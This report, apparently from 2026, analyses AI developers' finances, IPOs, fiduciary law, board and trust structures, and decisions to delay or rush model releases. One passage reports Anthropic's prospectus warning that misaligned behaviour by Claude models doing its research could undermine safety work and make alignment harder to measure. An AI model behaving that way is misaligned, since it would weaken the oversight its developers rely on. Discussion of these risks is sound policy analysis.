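The later bills are harder to meet. Anthropic owes about $378 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, or $116 billion a year, while its annualized third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55% of its revenue on computing. To keep to that share, it would need revenue of about $211 billion a year, roughly three times the present rate. Revenue would reach that level in about nine months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, and in about three years if it grew by 47% a year. The slower rate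 would be roughly enough, because the bills are spread over several years. Anthropic could therefore grow much more slowly than it does now and still meet its commitments, but it would have to keep growing fast. This estimate is rough, since Anthropic can cancel some contracts and will probably sign others.

When computing costs are fixed in advance, growth is very profitable. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025. A year later, it spent 55% of its revenue on computing, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered. If sales fell short, the company would still owe those fixed costs, so most of the missing revenue would be lost profit.

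Some of Anthropic's future funding also depends on growth. Google offers it up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but can defer the part tied to revenue targets if Anthropic's sales over the previous twelve months are too low. Zinner reports that Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets before. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, whether or not the expansion makes a profit. Together the two offers come to about a quarter of Anthropic's cash and credit, so the company could continue without them, though losing them would hurt it.

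### How much revenue depends on a leading model

Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. Herrera and Kahn report that in June the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, revenue that customers have contracted for but Anthropic has not yet earned. At the third-quarter rate, that is about eight weeks of sales. Anthropic offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would make its income more predictable.

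Anthropic seems to put its next model ahead of its current one. According to Herrera and Kahn, in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Zinner puts all computing at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion, which is less than Herrera and Kahn's research figure alone, so the two must be counting different things. By either count, most of the money went on something other than answering customers' requests.

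The third quarter is a partial test of what happens when a developer's models fall behind competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth largely to "a rough patch in terms of relative practical model quality". He writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible summer lull. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth would have been about 52% without these reductions, so they explain little of the fall from 144%.

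Even if Mowshowitz is right, revenue rose by 47% during the difficult period. Revenue would have fallen if customers left as soon as a rival had a better model. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that existing customers spend at least 40% more with Anthropic after a year, and perhaps 70% more. Some of that increase must depend on better models, but businesses that have built software around one developer's model also have to pay to switch.

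Mowshowitz reads the core plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. The prospectus may exaggerate the plan's promise because Anthropic needs to persuade people to buy shares. But it also gives shareholders reason to expect faster AI research, and they may be disappointed if the company slows it down.

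### What a six-week slip could cost

An invented example gives a sense of how much Anthropic might lose by waiting. Suppose that revenue would grow by another 47% in the next quarter, from $17 billion to about $25 billion, and that all of this growth depends on a new model released on the first day. If the release slips by six weeks in a 13-week quarter, Anthropic earns at the old rate for six weeks and at the new rate for seven:

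17 × 6/13 + 25 × 7/13 ≈ $21 billion

The delay costs about $3.7 billion, or 15% of the quarter's revenue. Most of that comes out of profit, because the computing bills hardly change. The lost revenue is more than six times the third quarter's operating loss, but only 2.5% of Anthropic's cash and credit. A manager who wants to report a profit next quarter has a much stronger reason to release on time than one who only needs the company to survive.

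The $3.7 billion is an upper bound on the loss in that quarter, provided that existing customers stay. Some growth would happen without a new model. If existing customers' spending grows by 40% a year, or about 9% a quarter, the loss falls to $3.0 billion. If it grows by 70% a year, the loss falls to $2.6 billion. Growth may also slow for other reasons, as Anthropic told investors to expect, which would make the loss smaller. A six-week delay in pretraining also need not delay any release by six weeks, because the company can keep improving and selling models it has already pretrained.

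Later quarters could add to the loss. If every later model also arrived six weeks late and growth otherwise continued at 47% a quarter, revenue would stay about 16% below its original path. The loss could be larger still if a rival signed up customers during the gap and kept them. The cost of waiting would then depend on what rivals do, as in the race models.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish accounts like Anthropic's. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI earned a combined $100 billion or so in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*). Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If it earns between $17 billion and $25 billion in the fourth quarter, OpenAI and the others would account for the remaining $42 billion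 to $50 billion, roughly.

Morningstar estimates the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle at about $750 billion in 2026, and expects it to approach $1 trillion in 2027. The gap between this spending and AI developers' revenue is not a loss, because the four companies have many other customers and the equipment lasts for years. But Morningstar calls the spending a "build-it-and-they-will-come assumption". The cloud companies need AI sales to grow several times over, so a developer that slowed down would let down some of its own suppliers and shareholders.

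Morningstar also warns that trouble at one of these companies could spread quickly because they own shares in and buy from one another. A developer's slowdown could reduce a cloud company's orders, a chip maker's sales and the value of both companies' stakes in the developer. The suppliers would therefore have reason to object to a slowdown even if the developer could afford to wait.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing offers some evidence about this pressure. On 12 September, Sam Altman told Fortune that a listing now would be "ill-advised", which put it off until at least 2027 (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Altman cited unfinished safety work, but this proves little, because an executive might also want to wait for a better price or keep the accounts private for longer. Staying private also doesn't free OpenAI from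 its investors, since part of Amazon's investment is conditional.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company's Claude models now write much of its code and carry out a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour by these models could undermine that work, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. So the faster research it plans to compete on could also make its safety work less reliable.

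Companies have good reason to list every danger in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over risks it leaves out. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the danger or will act on it. A statement about what the company has already done is stronger evidence, because the company could be sued if it is false.

Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also disclosed that it had already delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft.

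Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He reads the October version as ruling out pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities) unless the whole industry does it. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but go no further. A month later it went a little further, with its 14-day wait and its pause in launches, but by then the share sale had already brought in investors' money.

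Critics had noticed the timing before the prospectus appeared. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Dario Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The sale was in fact delayed by several weeks, but Amodei's essay cannot explain the change, because Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) had reported a later timetable on 6 September, before he published the essay.

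### How customers reacted

Customers who build products on a developer's models often count on the next model to improve those products. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September calls to slow down unsettled some startups in this position. Randall noted that a coordinated slowdown could also affect financial advisers, many of whom have business plans that assume better AI tools.

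Customers who worry about a slowdown don't necessarily leave. A developer that slows down alone faces the most customer pressure, because a startup that uses its models can move to a competitor. If all the leading developers slow down together, the startup has nowhere better to go and may spend less than it had planned. No figures yet show how many customers have left a developer because it slowed down alone.

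### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, compared the company's resulting value of about $1.3 trillion with the $2 trillion people had originally expected.

That comparison exaggerates the disappointment, because the $1.3 trillion leaves out shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. With those included, the company was worth about $1.8 trillion at the first day's close and about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. If the $2 trillion target also included them, Anthropic sold its shares for about a quarter less than it had hoped. It still raised $93.5 billion, close to the $100 billion it had considered in September.

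On 24 November, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price of $83 for the first time. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) linked the fall to a broad decline in technology shares, doubts about high AI valuations and rising interest rates. Nvidia had just had its worst week since 2008, after its chief executive resigned. None of these explanations involves Anthropic's safety policies.

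Investors were still paying for a great deal of expected growth. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, treated the speed of Anthropic's development as part of what shareholders had bought, naming a slowdown in building data centres as a risk because it could affect that speed.

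Slower growth would probably reduce Anthropic's value without destroying it. An analyst at PitchBook valued the company at $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. The lower figure is a drop of about 11%, less than the shares lost in their first few days of trading.

### How to read a share price

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement on a particular day came from a particular piece of news. The analyst first looks at a period before the event, often 100 trading days or more, to see how the share usually moves with the market:

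expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds to market moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market falls by 1%, the share's expected return is −1.5%. If the share actually falls by 3%, its abnormal return is −1.5%.

The analyst then checks whether an abnormal return of this size is unusual. If the share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 1.5% is within normal variation. To be statistically significant by the usual convention, the abnormal return would have to exceed about 3.9% in either direction. Even then, the analyst can attribute the movement to the news only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened at the same time.

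AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay of 12 September. Randall reported that investors feared an industry-wide slowdown would hurt companies across the sector. One would expect such a fall if investors reward speed. But Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so the fall mainly reflects what investors thought a slowdown would do to suppliers and other AI companies.

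Other events make it hard to tell why investors sold on Monday. On the day the essay came out, Altman had also postponed OpenAI's listing, which alone could mean less money for chips. Earlier that week, a researcher who had worked at both companies had resigned, saying they were "gambling with our lives". An Anthropic research leader had then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An investor who sold might have been worried about slower progress, less funding, future regulation or the technology itself.

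Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors might not see the calls as bad news. He pointed out that the companies were not offering to cancel their listings, stop increasing their use of computing or stop training models. If investors agreed with him, the price movement on 14 September is weak evidence of how they would react to a real slowdown.

Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November as Amodei described the training delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, or even that they did not mind it, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Only the additional measures, such as the pause in launches and the 14-day wait, could have surprised anyone who had read the prospectus.

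Buying by index funds is another possible explanation. These funds buy the shares in an index, and the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Investors knew this in advance and could have bought earlier, but many index funds buy as close to the change as possible. Other AI shares were also moving for separate reasons.

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, far too few to estimate α, β or the usual size of an abnormal return, so a proper event study was not possible. The shares had fallen by about 10% in the two sessions after their first close, and by as much as 7% more on 24 November. If the standard deviation of daily returns was around 5%, which is only a guess, a rise of 8% would not be statistically significant even before allowing for the market's own movement.

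A simple calculation also suggests that the effect of a short delay would be hard to detect. Suppose a delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and changed nothing else. For investors who want a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that is about $16 billion, which is a large sum but tiny compared with the share's daily swings. The effect would stand out clearly only if investors believed that rivals would gain lasting ground during the delay.

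### Why shareholders have little control

Shareholders can also put pressure on a company by voting, but at Anthropic the other shareholders cannot outvote the founders. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If that company opposed a proposal to slow down or speed up development, the proposal would fail even if every other voting shareholder backed it. A trust separately chooses most of the directors.

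Public shareholders have not yet voted on a safety proposal at Anthropic, which listed only in November. Even if a proposal failed, the vote could embarrass the founders. Index funds, which will be among the largest shareholders, will have little leverage beyond such votes, because they have to own what the index contains and so can't sell in protest. Intropic, a firm that analyses indexes, estimates that they could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

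Share prices can still influence founders who control the votes. A higher price lets the company raise more money by selling fewer shares, and makes shares more attractive as pay. The founders also own shares, so they have a personal stake in the price. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. But shareholders can't dismiss them for letting the price fall, so they can choose to accept the financial losses.

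### Could slowing down be good business?

Slowing down, which this report has so far treated as a sacrifice for safety, may be in developers' commercial interest. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. On this reading, developers want to slow down because training costs have outgrown the returns. A joint slowdown would let them earn more from the models they already have, without losing customers to a rival that trains a better one.

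Anthropic's accounts give this explanation only limited support. Computing costs fell from twice its revenue to 55% of revenue in a year, so returns were outgrowing these costs. But its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. The $600 million in price cuts and discounts also suggests that competition is reducing what the company can charge, as Nolan notes. If those trends continued, a joint slowdown would become more attractive.

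Fixed contracts limit what Anthropic could save by slowing down, because it owes its main suppliers minimum payments whether or not it trains a model. It could use the machines freed from training to serve customers, and would then need less of the expensive short-term computing it bought in the third quarter. But that would pay off only if demand for its existing models were high enough to use those machines.

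Developers can also have both sincere and commercial motives for seeking a slower pace. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that a slower pace would also help developers strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models have created. In AI, an overhang usually means an existing capability that nobody has yet put to use. A developer with unused capabilities could keep finding new sales for a while without a new model.

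Under both explanations, developers would ask for a joint slowdown and hesitate to act alone. A company that fears disaster doesn't want a less careful rival to take the lead, and one that fears falling profits doesn't want to lose customers to that rival. Public calls for an industry-wide rule therefore don't show which motive is stronger. Spending plans are more informative, because a developer that wanted to escape the cost of the race would order less computing. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's commitments had risen to $900.9 billion by the time trading began on 19 November.

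## What company charters and legal duties allow

Anthropic's accounts suggest it could afford to delay a model by several weeks. Company law and Anthropic's charter determine whether its directors may choose to do so and whether anyone could make them. The charter is the document that sets out the company's purpose and who elects its directors.

### What directors owe shareholders

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule their decisions. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. In Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated, directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders (the duty of loyalty).

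The directors of an ordinary company can give up revenue for safety. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. A board that delays a model can cite lawsuits, theft or a damaged reputation as threats to long-term profit, and a judge will rarely ask whether the board weighed them correctly.

But directors can't say that shareholders' returns don't matter. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The directors argued that the measure protected the site's culture of public service, but the court held that people who choose to run a for-profit company must accept the duties that come with it.

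Ordinary company law also gives directors little reason to consider harm to outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider the damage its pursuit of profit did to those other companies. The court dismissed the case because directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that one company. Models of an AI race that assume firms ignore harm to others are therefore fairly close to the legal position.

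Directors may be liable if they pay no attention at all to a danger. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019 let a shareholder sue the directors for allegedly making no real effort to monitor food safety. An AI company's board could probably meet this standard by having a safety committee that meets and reads reports, even if the board then approved a risky release.

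### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic states its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

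The statute doesn't say how much weight directors should give each interest. They meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. For example, Anthropic's board could approve a costly six-week delay because a model needs more testing, or reject it because a less careful rival would take the lead. A court would probably uphold either decision, so the law allows restraint but doesn't require it.

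Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, so someone who fears a dangerous model can't sue them under it on that basis. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

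Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. At its May valuation, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, whereas $2 million bought about 24,000 shares at the November offer price. Plaintiffs could sue over too much caution as well as too little. Amazon and Google could also sue, even though their shares carry no vote on general matters. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%.

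A plaintiff would find it much harder to win than to sue, because the court would mainly examine how the directors reached their decision. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a plaintiff might at best win an order to reconsider. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal form could still lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

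### The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, so in principle they could give up any amount of profit for it.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that he returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him then left. No one had the legal power to force this outcome. Shareholders did not elect the directors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board.

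The pressure came from people who could take their work or money elsewhere. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing and had rights to its technology, promised them jobs, so they could have continued much of their work there. Many also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and that sale would probably have fallen through.

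According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. They may have been right about their legal duty, but holding out might have done little to slow AI development. Almost all the staff might have left to build similar models at Microsoft, under an ordinary corporate board.

The crisis showed that a board can lose control of a company without losing any of its legal powers, but it is an imperfect test of whether a board could impose a safety delay. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors also explained very little to the staff. A board that stopped a release and showed employees an alarming test result might keep much of their support, especially now that so many employees have signed the petition for slower development.

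### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had some authority over the plan because they supervise charities in their states. After talks with both, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

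The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's power is clearer than the old board's because it can stop a model without dismissing anyone.

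The attorneys general also obtained a stricter duty than Delaware law normally imposes. On safety and security questions, directors of OpenAI's commercial company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. But they still decide what the mission requires, so a director who sincerely believed humanity would be safer if OpenAI stayed ahead could vote for a hurried release.

Altman, or someone he designates, usually decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee has to overrule him to stop a release he supports. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would often be reviewing a company they help to run. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled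 by the potential for profits".

OpenAI has kept a few people outside this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote. The foundation still has a financial reason to want the company to grow. Its stake was worth roughly $190 billion at February's valuation, and the foundation can give away more if the company is worth more.

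The attorneys general can enforce these conditions, which gives the public a representative it lacks at an ordinary company. But they can also agree to relax the conditions. Fortune (2026) quoted Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, who said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because the structure made it hard to list at a good price. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, which removes the immediate reason to ask for changes.

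None of the conditions stops employees from leaving, as they threatened to do in 2023. OpenAI now buys computing from several companies, so no single supplier is in quite the position Microsoft was in then. But its employees' shares are worth far more now, so they have more to lose from a decision that sharply lowers the company's value.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people without a financial stake a say in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's own lawyers, describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

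The prospectus provides for five trustees, but one seat was empty when Anthropic filed it in November. The other four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They hold no shares in Anthropic and serve one-year terms, renewable indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee.

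Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former central banker may be able to stand up to a chief executive, but would have to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic (2026), announcing Bernanke's appointment, called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a release, they could advise against it or replace their directors with people willing to overrule Dario Amodei, but the model might be on sale before the new directors met. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar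 at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide on releases.

The trust's powers also have no effect unless it uses them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but in early October one of its four seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed.

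Anthropic's trustees are independent of management while they serve, but can join it afterwards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. The prospect of such a job could make other trustees reluctant to upset the company, though nothing suggests that it affected Cuéllar's decisions. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that risk.

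### What the listing changed

Before the listing, the main doubt about the trust was whether investors could abolish it. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked developers' safety practices, had argued that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything they disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported in October that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

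The listing gave Anthropic's insiders more power. Previously, investors with preferred shares elected one director and common shareholders elected two. Now all three seats go to a general vote, which the seven co-founders control through their special share. The company also created a class of shares for employees that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is safer from impatient investors but still exposed to the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board, and at Anthropic that alliance would have formal voting power.

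The founders' power should eventually end, because the special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Until then, if most of them can't agree on a vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes.

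After the trust's control of Anthropic's board lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This will slow any hostile takeover, since a buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Until then, the trust's control exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's rule that its nominating committee be independent. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so she hears of proposed trustees before they are appointed.

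### Founders who control the votes

Insiders also control the other main developers, usually through shares with extra votes:

| Company | Who controls it | Basis of control |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes between them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of the votes |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk | Nearly four fifths of the votes before its June listing |
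| Anthropic | Its seven co-founders, alongside the trust | 50.1% of general votes, but only three of seven board seats |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The right to appoint and remove every director |

Zuckerberg and Musk are the chief executives of the companies they control. Either could order a delay or reject one, and could vote to replace the board if it disagreed. Page and Brin have no such executive role, and neither has a majority of the votes alone, so the decision at Alphabet would normally fall to the managers and directors they leave in place. Shareholders could sue, but the business judgment rule would protect most honest decisions to delay or speed up development.

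After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over their most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. A subsidiary's managers can get such protection only if the parent company agrees to it.

Anthropic's founders have unusually large voting power relative to their ownership. Each holds about 240 million shares, which Lichtenberg's figures imply is about 1.4% of the company, or 10% for all seven. The special share has no financial value, so they could give away almost all their other shares and keep control. They would then personally gain less if the share price rose, but also lose less if a mistake destroyed the company's value.

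Investors have been fairly willing to buy shares on such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves results, because founders of promising companies may be better placed to demand control. But these figures make it harder for a developer to argue that the market forces it to give shareholders control.

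### Who benefits from the protection

Strong insider control has an advantage for safety. At a company without it, investors unhappy about a costly delay can campaign for new directors or support a takeover. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and did not need the new shareholders' approval.

The same protection would have covered Amodei if he had decided to train the model early. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the description fits founders at least as well. Outsiders can't vote founders out, and mostly can't sue them for balancing profit and safety badly. Kahn reports that critics also object to how little say public shareholders have. Giving shareholders more power would make managers more accountable to them, but shareholders may want faster growth.

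A founder who controls the votes can also abandon the company's public purpose. Musk's company xAI, which later became part of SpaceX, began as a Nevada benefit corporation. It dropped that status by May 2024, but this wasn't widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

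## How developers have decided to release, delay or withhold models

Company charters leave decisions about speed to a few founders, executives and directors. The public record allows a comparison of six of their decisions between April 2025 and November 2026:

| Date and company | The plan | What rivals were doing | What the company did | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, OpenAI | Release its o3 model within days | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March | Gave some testers less than a week, then released o3 | Eight people spoke to a newspaper |
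| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities | Advancing fast, by Anthropic's account | Dropped the unconditional promise | Its published policy |
| July and August 2026, OpenAI | Keep training its latest models | Anthropic said it had no need to pause | Paused some training for two weeks | Its own statement |
| Summer 2026, Anthropic | Keep training unreleased models | OpenAI had paused some training | Paused the riskier parts for several weeks | Its own statement, made on 1 September |
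| September 2026, OpenAI | Launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October | Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Cancelled the launch | Its head of safety systems gave an interview |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Start pretraining its next model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | Moved the start to January or later | Its chief executive's essay |

### Tests cut from months to days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, eight people familiar with the process told the *Financial Times*. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons through problems before answering. The sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. It released o3 five days after the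 article appeared.

Automation can explain part of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It is less useful for finding unexpected capabilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also noted that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. These accounts are the most direct evidence that competition has shortened testing, but they cover one company in one period and come mostly from people who were worried enough to talk to a reporter.

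In 2025 some developers also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. When the document is late, customers use the model before outsiders can check the tests, although the company may have finished testing on time. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time of release, so this practice should now be rarer.

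### Permission to follow a careless rival

The day before it released o3, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. A new clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing the rules would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Anthropic had added a similar clause to its own policy in October 2024.

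A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But the clauses make each company's caution depend on the least careful developer, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether it has met the conditions.

OpenAI is not known to have used its clause. The clause may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

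### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one needed. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

The company changed the details several times. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

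Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise to pause. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical account of the change, says that Anthropic will now pause only if its leaders judge that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger has become "material". According to The Next Web, the new version commits Anthropic to matching competitors' safety efforts but not to exceeding them.

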